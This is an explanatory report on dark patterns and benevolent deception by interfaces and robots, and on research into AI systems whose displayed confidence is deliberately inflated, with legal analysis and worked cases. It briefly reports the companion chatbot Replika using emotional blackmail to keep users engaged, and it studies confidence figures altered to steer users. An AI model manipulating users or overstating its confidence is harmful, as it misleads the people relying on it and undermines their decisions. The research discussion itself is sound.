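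Confirmshaming is a dark pattern that makes people feel guilty about refusing an offer, perhaps with a button that reads "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price". The clothing company Savage X Fenty let customers join its membership scheme online but made them call to cancel. The grocery service Instacart kept its delivery workers' phones beeping until the workers accepted lower-paying jobs. The workers knew why their phones were beeping, but this did not make the sound easier to ignore.

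Other dark patterns do depend on a false belief. Shopping websites often display a countdown to the end of an offer. An earlier team led by Mathur examined such timers and found that more than 40% either restarted at zero or made no difference to the offer.

Mathur and colleagues describe dark patterns by six attributes. Only two concern information: causing false beliefs, and hiding or delaying what people need to know. The other four concern the choices themselves. A design may remove an option, make one option harder to take than another, conceal how it influences people, or put one group of users at a disadvantage.

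Deception and dark patterns therefore overlap only partly. A fake countdown is both. Making customers telephone to cancel is a dark pattern but doesn't deceive them. A progress bar that speeds up at the end may deceive someone at a cash machine, but it is hardly a dark pattern, because the customer has nothing to decide.

The rehabilitation robot is more difficult to classify, because its false reading makes patients push harder than they otherwise would. Under Gray and colleagues' definition, it is probably a dark pattern, like a website that slips an unwanted magazine subscription into a shopping basket. A useful boundary would have to separate deception that helps patients build hand strength from deception that sells shoppers something they don't want.

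### Motive, gain, steering and objection

Mathur and colleagues suggest four values that a dark pattern may undermine, without choosing among them: the user's welfare, the welfare of society, the aims of existing law, and the user's autonomy. The law can determine which designs are illegal, but not why anyone should object to them. The other three values suggest drawing the line according to who benefits and whether the design steers people's choices. The line could also depend on the designer's motive or on whether users would object if they found out about the deception.

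The term "benevolent deception" implies a good motive, but motive is an unreliable way to distinguish it from a dark pattern. Suppose the staff of a meditation app sincerely believe that regular practice prevents depression, so they hide the cancel button to stop members from giving up after a bad week. The hidden button still obstructs members who want to cancel. A bank, on the other hand, might add soothing stripes to its progress bars purely to reduce complaints, and harm nobody. In a large company, there may be no clear motive at all. A team can test two cancellation pages on thousands of customers and keep the one that loses fewer of them, which may be the more confusing page even though nobody set out to confuse people.

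One way to identify dark patterns is to ask who gains and who loses, which avoids guessing what designers were thinking. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) takes this approach, looking for departures from a feature's standard function that benefit the designer at the user's expense. But suppose a supermarket app falsely lists crisps as out of stock so that shoppers buy fruit, which earns the shop less. The test would not class this as a dark pattern, because the shoppers gain and the shop loses. Most shoppers would still feel tricked, and the switch might not help those buying crisps for a party.

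The gains are also hard to measure, because people want different things and change their minds. Mathur and colleagues note that a design can be acceptable to its user and still be bad for others. For example, some games encourage players to let the company send invitations to all their friends. A player may think this is a fair exchange even though the friends receive spam.

A rule against steering people would cover the supermarket case, because the app has taken over the shopper's decision, but it would also cover too much. Many employers enrol their staff in a retirement savings plan unless they opt out, and participation rises because people rarely get round to changing a default. Behavioural economists call this a nudge, because it steers people but leaves them free to choose something else. The arrangement is truthful and easy to reverse, yet the rule would treat it like a pre-ticked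 box that signs customers up for advertising. The rule would also miss a robot that secretly records a house guest, because the robot does not steer the guest.

A better test in these cases is whether users would object if they learned of the design. Few employees would mind finding out why their employer chose the default, but most house guests would object to the recording. Gray and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition of sneaking, which leads users into an action "they would likely object to". Bok's publicity test puts the question to a reasonable public instead of the person affected.

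However, people do not always object to what harms them. Mathur and colleagues describe online services that borrow techniques from the gambling industry, such as unpredictable rewards, to keep people engaged. A player who learns that a favourite game does this may not mind, and may keep playing late into the night. Lupoli and colleagues' experiments showed that people do not always welcome what helps them, either.

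A better test combines steering and objection, so that a deception counts as a dark pattern when it steers a decision and the person making that decision would object on learning how. By this test the hidden cancel button is a dark pattern, even if the meditation app's staff are kind. The rehabilitation display steers how hard patients push, but most would probably accept that, provided the false reading doesn't also persuade them to give up the treatment. The test still misses the late-night player, and someone with advanced dementia may not understand the deception well enough to object. In such cases somebody has to judge the harm directly.

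### One padded wait in three versions

Suppose a tax preparation website can check a return in a fifth of a second. Customers who got an instant answer used to doubt it and submit their return again, so the site now displays "Checking your return" for three seconds. The check is real, and customers are wrong only about how long it took.

The company then extends the wait to 30 seconds. It shows customers messages that the site is comparing hundreds of deductions, then offers the finished return for $60 on the next page. Buell and Norton's experiments suggest that some customers will value the return more after watching this apparent work, although the software finished the return before the first message appeared.

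Finally, the company delays cancellations. It tells customers on its site that it needs 72 hours to process a cancellation, although the software could close the account in a second. It charges any renewal fee that falls due in the meantime.

| Wait | Motive | Who gains | Decision it steers | Would customers object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds of checking | Reassuring customers | Both sides, slightly | Whether to submit again | Probably few |
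| 30 seconds before a $60 fee | Making the price seem fair | The company, and perhaps the customer | Whether to pay | Probably most |
| 72 hours to cancel | Keeping the customer's money | The company | Whether to leave | Almost all |

The three-second wait does not clearly cross any of the boundaries. It steers people slightly, but only away from a pointless second submission.

The 30-second wait crosses the boundaries of motive, steering and objection. It may also cross the boundary of gain, depending on the price. If an accountant would have charged $200, the customer may still have got a bargain. But the company has given them a false reason to think so, and without it they might have looked for a site that charged $20.

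The 72-hour wait crosses all four boundaries, and real services have used similar delays. Baroni and colleagues describe an app in which people had to go through several menus to find an option labelled "Cancel My Account", which is not quite the same as deleting it. They then saw a long message that said how sorry the company was and asked them to email the support team, which could take up to 72 hours to respond. Gray and colleagues classify delayed account deletion as a kind of roach motel.

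Honesty would fix the 30-second wait but not the 72-hour one. If customers knew that the site had prepared the return in a fifth of a second, they could decide whether it was worth $60. But if the company admitted that it could close accounts immediately and chose to wait three days and charge customers, they would be just as stuck. The lie about processing mainly leads customers to blame the computer instead of the company.

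A delay before deletion can also be fair. A photo service might stop charging a customer immediately but keep their pictures for two weeks, in case they deleted the account in anger. The customer can still leave at once, and the delay gives them time to change their mind.

### Robots that disarm their owners

A robot can influence people before it displays a message or speaks. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, of Victoria University of Wellington, argued in 2019 that cuteness can be a dark pattern in home robots. In a summary for The Conversation, they wrote that a cute robot appears vulnerable and in need of protection, which makes people forget how much access it has to their personal data. The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming* describes such robots as having cameras and internet connections and recognising the faces and voices of family and friends.

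A new generation of home robots has revived the worry. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) reports a warning by co-director Ryan Calo that bonding with adorable machines could make people less safe. His basic objection is that "someone else designed and controls" any technology in the home.

A robot's large eyes and round face may lead people to believe falsely that it is harmless, even though these features state nothing false. Gray and colleagues include cuteness in their catalogue because it can lead people to misjudge a robot's risks. But the robot seal Paro is cute too, and much of its value lies in being pleasant to hold. Narwane similarly argues that chatbots' friendly social cues help people and deceive them at the same time. A designer therefore can't find the boundary between benevolent deception and dark patterns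 by examining the cues alone.

The combined test depends on what the cuteness leads people to decide. Someone stroking Paro usually has no decision to make, but the owner of a connected robot has to decide whether to leave it switched on in the bedroom. That owner might be annoyed to learn that the company had chosen the robot's face to stop them from thinking about the camera. Researchers could test whether cuteness has this effect by giving people robots with identical cameras, some shaped like puppies and others like loudspeakers, and comparing how many owners in each group covered the lens.

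Robots can also make people less wary by claiming to have feelings. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani describe an experiment in which the robot Nao tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. Telling them that it would be happy if they used its guess worked significantly better than telling them that its computer vision system had counted the beans, even though the robot's happiness was no evidence of how many there were.

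Babel and colleagues' draft framework sorts machines into four levels according to how human they claim to be.

| Level | What the machine does | Example | When the draft would permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims no human qualities | A delivery robot that doesn't speak | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Seems human in some ways but reminds people that it is a machine | An assistant that looks up information | As the standard for most uses |
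| 2 | Implies that it has intentions of its own | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
| 3 | Claims feelings, desires or a lasting self | A companion that says it loves its user | In rare life-or-death cases |

Every level would require explicit consent from the user or a guardian. Babel and colleagues want that consent to come from a conversation about the machine's aims, methods and risks, with examples, rather than from a paragraph in a user agreement.

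The levels measure how falsely a machine presents itself, but not the purpose of the falsehood. According to Babel and colleagues, a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" reaches Level 3 unless it corrects itself, which puts it alongside Replika, a companion chatbot that tells users it loves and misses them. Researchers have recorded Replika using emotional blackmail to keep people talking, whereas the vacuum cleaner's joke does its owner no harm. A shop robot that reminds customers it is only a machine would be at Level 1, but it could do more harm than the vacuum cleaner by nagging them to buy insurance.

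One of the exceptions for Level 3 also looks doubtful. Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell someone having chemotherapy that it will be very upset if they don't take their medication. This is confirmshaming, though with a kinder motive than usual. The patient may have a good reason to stop, such as side effects they can no longer bear, and pity for a machine is a poor reason to continue.

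Their other example is a robot that tells a suicidal person it would miss them. That is easier to defend, since the robot might only need to keep the person safe until human help arrives. But nobody could hold the required conversation about consent at such a moment, so the person would need to have agreed beforehand.

### What the law asks

Good motives are not a general defence under the main European and American rules. The rules differ in how much weight they give to good results.

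The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Under Article 25 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), a platform must not use an interface that "deceives or manipulates" people or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule therefore covers truthful dark patterns as well as deceptive ones. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) sorted 59 known patterns by whether they deceive, manipulate or otherwise impair decisions.

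*DSA Recital 67*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes dark patterns as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a platform can't escape the rule by showing that it meant well. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) argues that EU rules on dark patterns protect autonomy. If so, a platform could break them even by tricking people into something that was good for them.

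The Digital Services Act (DSA) may also cover the game player who doesn't object to staying up until three in the morning. In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok. *TikTok under the DSA* (University of Luxembourg, 2026) describes their focus as how platforms control users' behaviour and engagement through design. Such a case does not require the platform to have lied to anyone.

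However, the rule has large gaps. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover a rehabilitation robot or the tax website. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Under the consumer rules, a misleading practice is unfair if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision they would not otherwise have made. This test depends on the practice's effect on that decision, so the tax company could not defend its 30-second wait by saying that customers enjoyed it. The Commission has been consulting on a Digital Fairness Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* notes that the consultation describes dark patterns in similar terms.

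The EU's AI Act covers robots and chatbots as well as platforms, but sets a higher threshold. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique materially impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm.

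Article 5 therefore does not ban deception that causes no serious harm, but a good motive alone is no defence. According to the recitals, the ban should also not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards such as explicit consent. A clinic would probably be safe if its patients had agreed to a display that under-reports their effort. A clinic that kept the under-reporting secret would have a weaker claim to this exemption, but it might still escape the ban if nobody came to significant harm.

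Babel and colleagues consider Level 3 machines legally questionable under Article 5. That seems right for a companion that frightens a vulnerable person out of seeking help, but not for the vacuum cleaner. They also point to Article 50, which requires AI systems to tell the people who interact with them that they are AI. This protects users only modestly, because a companion can disclose that it is an AI and then say that it misses its user.

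In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Mathur and colleagues explain that the Commission judges deception by whether a practice leaves a reasonable consumer with a false or misleading impression. The impression must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The company's intention does not matter. The 30-second wait could easily be deceptive under this rule, but the three-second wait probably affects no decision relevant to the Commission.

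A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone, but it must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company accused of unfairness can therefore argue that its design does more good than harm, which is no defense to a charge of deception. That argument would be hard to make for the 72-hour wait, which takes customers' money and gives them nothing in return. The penalties can be large. Gray and colleagues cite a $245 million judgment against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, for using manipulative designs to encourage purchases.

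California's privacy law bars companies from using dark patterns to obtain certain kinds of consent. It defines them as interfaces "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. A company that steered people into sharing their medical records could therefore break the law even if it wanted to help them.

Consumer law fits dementia care less well. A nursing home that buys a robot cat knows what it is buying, so the seller has not misled its customer. The only person with a false belief is the resident who thinks the cat is alive. She has bought nothing and may have no decision to make about it, so rules about purchases probably would not help her.

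## What happens when AI confidence is misreported

When an AI system labels a photograph of a mole "benign, 90%", the percentage is its displayed confidence, the stated probability that its advice is right. People use this figure to decide what to do. In 2022, three researchers at Stanford University reported that people made better decisions when an AI showed more confidence than it had. Later experiments give much less reason to expect this benefit.

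### What an accurate figure leaves out

An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A result of zero means perfect calibration. Many neural networks are overconfident. For example, an overconfident weather model might predict a 90% chance of rain on certain days when it rains on only 70% of them.

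An AI's confidence figures can be calibrated without being useful. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, so that the stated probability must equal the average rate within each group. An AI that shows 70% beside every photograph and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

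Even an accurate figure that varies sensibly from case to case can lead to poor decisions. People often give advice less weight than it deserves. In the Stanford data, they left their answers unchanged about half the time, although the advice was usually better than their own judgement. They may also have information that the AI lacks. A doctor who has treated someone for years knows things that no scan shows, but can't tell from a percentage based on the scan alone how to combine the two.

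### The Stanford proposal

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) proposed adjusting an AI's displayed confidence to suit how people use advice. To collect data on this, they first asked American participants 32 two-choice questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone described in census data had a high income.

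Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale whose ends stood for the two possible answers. The distance from the middle showed how confident they were. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer again. The more confident they were, the more they earned for a right answer and lost for a wrong one.

The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without help. It was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants this. Its confidence was generally lower on harder questions and roughly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.074 between confidence and accuracy. Participants did not find out whether individual answers were correct.

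| Subject | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 35% |
| Income | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these 7,871 responses to build a two-step model of how people take advice. One small neural network estimated the probability that a person would change their response, and another estimated how far they would move it if they did. Both used the person's first response, the advice, and details such as age and sex. On the test set, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

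The researchers then searched for a way of altering the AI's confidence that would give the modelled people the best final answers. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If A is the log-odds of the AI's true confidence in its recommended answer, the screen shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

The number α controls how quickly displayed confidence rises with true confidence, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0, displayed confidence equals true confidence. As an illustration, with α = 1 and β = 1, a true 60% appears as 80%, 90% as 96%, and a coin toss as 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The best-fitting β was large, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice below a certain level of confidence.

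The model predicted that the altered figures would raise accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. To test this, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each topic and randomly gave them either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy was higher with the altered figures on nearly all the topics, and people changed their responses more often, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The researchers then tried the same formula in Britain, with 50 people for paintings and 50 for cities, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain was statistically significant with both countries combined (p = 0.009).

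The British test covered only paintings and cities, the two subjects on which the advice was most accurate (90% and 87%). The advice was 78% accurate on the other two. If participants were still told in the briefing that the advice was about 80% accurate, people looking at paintings started with too low an opinion of it, and the inflated confidence may have partly corrected this. Telling them truthfully that the advice was 90% accurate might have worked just as well.

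Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the altered confidence figure to a nudge for people who do not fully grasp what 70% means. Under their theory, inflating the figure isn't always best, since someone who trusts an AI too much would do better with a figure below the true one. They acknowledge that altered figures can mislead users and say the method is not ready for practical use. They had not tested it on experts or on people who had used the AI long enough to adapt to it.

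### When more reliance helps

Inflated confidence makes people follow an AI more often, which helps only if the AI is better than they are at those cases. Suppose a volunteer on a wildlife survey identifies birds from photographs and is right 65% of the time. Her AI correctly identifies 80% of common birds but only 50% of rare ones. When it reports its confidence truthfully, she follows it for 60% of the common birds and 30% of the rare ones. When it inflates its confidence, she follows it for 85% of the common birds and 60% of the rare ones.

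If her choice to follow the AI doesn't depend on whether it happens to be right about that photograph, her accuracy is

reliance × the AI's accuracy + (1 − reliance) × her own accuracy.

| Birds | With truthful figures | With inflated figures |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 65% = 74% | 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 65% ≈ 78% |
| Rare | 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 65% = 60.5% | 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 65% = 56% |

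The change in accuracy equals the extra reliance multiplied by the AI's accuracy minus the person's. The AI is 15 points more accurate than the person on common birds and 15 points less accurate on rare ones.

Inflating the AI's confidence can raise her overall accuracy while making her worse at identifying rare birds. If 700 of 1,000 photographs show common birds, her total of correct answers rises from about 700 to about 712, which a developer would call a success. But she also gets 13 or 14 more rare birds wrong, and the rare birds may be the reason for the survey. If fewer than about 55% of the photographs showed common birds, her total would fall.

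She could do much better than either result by following the AI on every common bird and ignoring it on every rare one, which would give her 755 correct answers. To do that, she needs to see the difference between 80% and 50%. A formula with a high minimum makes that difference harder to see because it raises the displayed confidence most for the weakest advice.

This arithmetic fits the Stanford results. Before seeing any advice, people in the first round were right about 64% of the paintings. The advice was 90% accurate, so they could gain a lot by relying on it more. They had much less to gain on the sarcasm and income tasks.

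### Results with overconfident and underconfident AI

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 participants to decide, with help from an AI, whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without help were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time in every group. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, with no feedback on their answers.

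| Average displayed confidence | Rate of following wrong advice | Rate of rejecting right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

People gained most from the accurate confidence figures. Inflating the figures made them follow the AI's advice more often, as it had at Stanford, but much of the extra advice they followed was wrong. The bird-survey formula would have predicted a slight improvement, since the AI was slightly more accurate than the participants. But the formula uses averages, and people were presumably right about some photographs that the AI got wrong, so inflated figures could lead them to give up correct answers.

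Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and the group trusted it about as much as others trusted the accurate one.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, telling them at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback during the ten practice photographs. Most now recognised the distortion, and those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice. But they also rejected more right advice, so they were no more accurate than people who hadn't been warned. They trusted both the AI's percentages and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

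Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right about half of them. The AI labelled each answer with high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. In seven the label was reversed, and in five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with matching labels, but by only 2 points after advice with reversed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from zero to 4 points, so there may have been no gain.

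Participants were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI showed high confidence. An index of how often they abandoned a right answer after receiving wrong advice was 0.46 when the AI showed high confidence and 0.14 when it showed low confidence. They also rated confident advice as more useful, giving it 2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 for unconfident advice. A company that judged its confidence display by user satisfaction would therefore be tempted to overstate the AI's confidence.

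The 18-point gap probably exaggerates the value of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues call their suitable labels calibrated, but those labels were never high on a wrong answer. A calibrated AI is still wrong on one in five of the answers it labels 80%, and it can't identify which ones. The reversed labels were also far more misleading than the Stanford formula, which raises confidence on right and wrong answers alike. The study is good evidence that people follow confident mistakes, but it doesn't directly test the Stanford proposal.

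### When the numbers feel wrong

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, offer some support for altering an accurate figure. They draw on prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, under which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. A stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

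where γ describes the size of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% feels like about 17%. An AI that wants a 79% chance to feel like 79% should therefore show 90%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played bank officers deciding whether to approve loans. Calibrating the AI made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Calibrating it and then applying the correction from prospect theory made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone. People's stated trust didn't change. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a separate study by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated.

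Nizri and colleagues measured whether people followed the predictions more closely, not whether they made better decisions. Decisions might have improved in the loan experiment, but there was no correct answer to whether someone should cancel a picnic. The correction also harms people who use the number as intended rather than going by feel. Suppose a couple have decided to move their wedding indoors if the chance of rain is above 15%. The true chance is 17%, but the corrected forecast shows 10%, so they keep the wedding outdoors.

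### Learning to see through the distortion

Most of these experiments ended before people had much chance to learn how far they could trust the figures. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people that chance over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether it was. The two colours always had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

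The AI was right half the time. For one group, the best rule was to believe it whenever it showed more than 50% confidence. For a second group, it was overconfident, and the best threshold was 75%. For a third, it was underconfident, and the best threshold was 25%. For the last group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
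|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for consistently inflated confidence within 50 rounds, and ended up doing as well with the overconfident AI as with the standard one. At first they believed the overconfident AI 62% of the time when it was wrong, but by the end this had fallen to 19%. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of that group never really learned to do it.

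Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to changes in its confidence. After each round, both shift in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 at the start of the experiment to −1.9 at the end, so participants would read a displayed 50% as about a 65% chance of being right at first, but only about 13% by the end.

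Inflated confidence is unlikely to bring a lasting benefit if users can learn to correct for it. If the bird-survey volunteer's AI shows 90% confidence when it is right 75% of the time, and she regularly finds out the correct answers, she will come to read 90% as 75% and lose whatever she gained by taking the figure at face value. The developer could inflate the figure further, but she could adjust again, and there is little room left below 100%. If an update later made the figures accurate, she might keep discounting them and reject good advice.

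The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants got immediate feedback in every round, the pattern was strong, and they had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Inflated confidence could keep its effect much longer in that setting, as it did for the people in Li and colleagues' first experiment who got no feedback. But when people can't discover the inflation, they also can't easily discover that it is doing harm.

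An AI's confidence may also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, making 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, and 40 more alone. Their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and remained closer to it afterwards, although their accuracy didn't improve. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. The AI was close to calibrated, so the study didn't test inflated confidence, but an AI that always seemed sure could plausibly leave people overconfident even after they stopped using it.

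### Confidence that takes account of the user

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose an honest alternative to misreporting confidence. They accept the Stanford finding that calibrated confidence doesn't always serve people well, but attribute it to users knowing things the AI does not. They suggest making the AI's confidence figure more specific by calculating it separately for each level of the user's own confidence.

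In a hypothetical example of the problem, an AI at a clinic estimates from scans how likely each patient is to have a disease. A doctor who has also examined the patient suspects the disease either strongly or weakly.

| AI's figure | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | Patients with the disease | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Strong | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 70% | Weak | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | Strong | 20 | 16 | 80% |
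| 60% | Weak | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients it gives a 70% chance of disease, 70 have it, and of the 100 it gives 60%, 60 do. But among patients whom the doctor only weakly suspects of having the disease, those given 60% are more likely to be ill than those given 70%. If treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 52%, the doctor should treat the weakly suspected patients given 60% but not those given 70%, though no sensible person would read the percentages that way.

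Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are cases in which someone who always trusts higher confidence figures more can never reach the best decisions, however well calibrated the AI is. They also prove that this difficulty goes away if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's, meaning that the true rate never falls when either becomes more confident.

One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which requires the AI to be calibrated within every group of cases and not just overall. Here, the cases are grouped by the user's own confidence. Software takes past cases in which the doctor had a weak suspicion, sorts them by the AI's original figure, and replaces each figure with the proportion of those patients who turned out to be ill. It does the same for strong suspicions. Instead of the AI's original estimates, the doctor in the example would then see true figures of 90%,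 50%, 80% or 55%, and could safely treat everyone above 52%.

To see whether this explains real decisions, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions from the Stanford group's published data. People with the AI's advice did better than people alone on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only on cities, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. The alignment may explain this result, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

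*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this more directly. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers biased which cards participants saw to control how well the AI's confidence aligned with the participants' own. In the two better-aligned groups, people who started with the wrong guess were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess than similar people in the worst-aligned group.

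That difference doesn't show how much a developer could gain by changing the AI's figures, because the groups had seen different selections of cards. To measure that gain, the researchers used data from 302 extra participants to recalculate the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned condition, then showed the new figures to another group of 100. This group made the best guess more often, by about 2 percentage points. The evidence of improvement was strong for people whose first guess had been right and weak for those whose first guess had been wrong. The honest method has produced only a modest gain so far, although it also removed only part of the misalignment.

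Practice might increase the gain. Someone who distinguishes four levels of their own confidence and ten levels of the AI's has 40 combinations to learn about. If the two kinds of confidence are perfectly aligned, they need to learn only four cut-off points, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) turns this into a mathematical result about regret, the total value a learner loses compared with someone who makes the best decisions from the start.

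In the worst case, any learner's regret can grow at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of levels of human confidence, B is the number of levels of AI confidence and T is the number of decisions. Under perfect alignment, one method keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many confidence levels the AI uses. On data from two earlier studies, a simulated learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect. In both the mathematical results and the simulations, the learner was an algorithm that found out the right answer after every decision, so people may benefit less.

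People learn from feedback to discount inflated confidence, which removes its benefit. When confidence is aligned, feedback instead helps them learn where to set their cut-offs.

The honest method is harder to use. The doctor has to record a suspicion before seeing the AI's figure, and the clinic needs enough past cases at each level of suspicion to calculate reliable rates. If the doctor's confidence drifted towards the AI's, as people's did in the income experiment, a "strong suspicion" might partly repeat what the AI had been showing, and the clinic would have to recalculate the rates from newer cases.

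## Whether the tests would permit misreported AI confidence

The writers who proposed tests for permissible deception mostly had doctors, robots and interfaces in mind, and none of them seems to have applied the tests to an AI's displayed confidence. This section therefore extends their arguments, and they might not accept every result.

Li and colleagues raise, but do not settle, the question of whether developers should have to keep an AI's stated confidence strictly in line with its accuracy or may adjust it with good intentions. They warn that when the stakes are high, or someone stands to gain, an adjusted figure could lead users into choices that harm them, and they call for an industry standard. James Zou, one of the Stanford researchers who tested inflated confidence, defends adjusting it in Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*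 (2022). Zou wants developers to train AI directly to improve people's performance, instead of aiming for the standard measures of a good model.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, under which Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The constitution defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not agreed to, and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. An inflated confidence figure breaks the rule on confidence however helpful it is, but it might not count as deception if users would welcome it.

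### Three cases

Players of a free quiz app win only points. They get 65% of questions right on their own, and the app's AI helper gets 85% right, but players often ignore the helper and keep a wrong answer. The developer raises the helper's displayed confidence so that players will listen to it.

A hospital uses software that examines photographs of moles and shows a doctor, on a screen patients never see, how likely each mole is to be harmless. The doctor often overrules the software when it is right, so its maker secretly raises the confidence it displays.

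A company sells a coding agent, an AI that writes software on its own, and charges for each task. The company raises the agent's displayed confidence so that engineers will give the agent more work. Its managers sincerely believe this saves their customers time.

| Test | Quiz helper | Diagnostic aid | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | Probably passes, for a while | Unproven | Probably fails |
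| Necessity | Doubtful | Unproven | Fails |
| Harm to others | Passes, unless players compete | Fails | Doubtful |
| Consent | Passes if players choose the setting | Fails | Fails |
| Publicity | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
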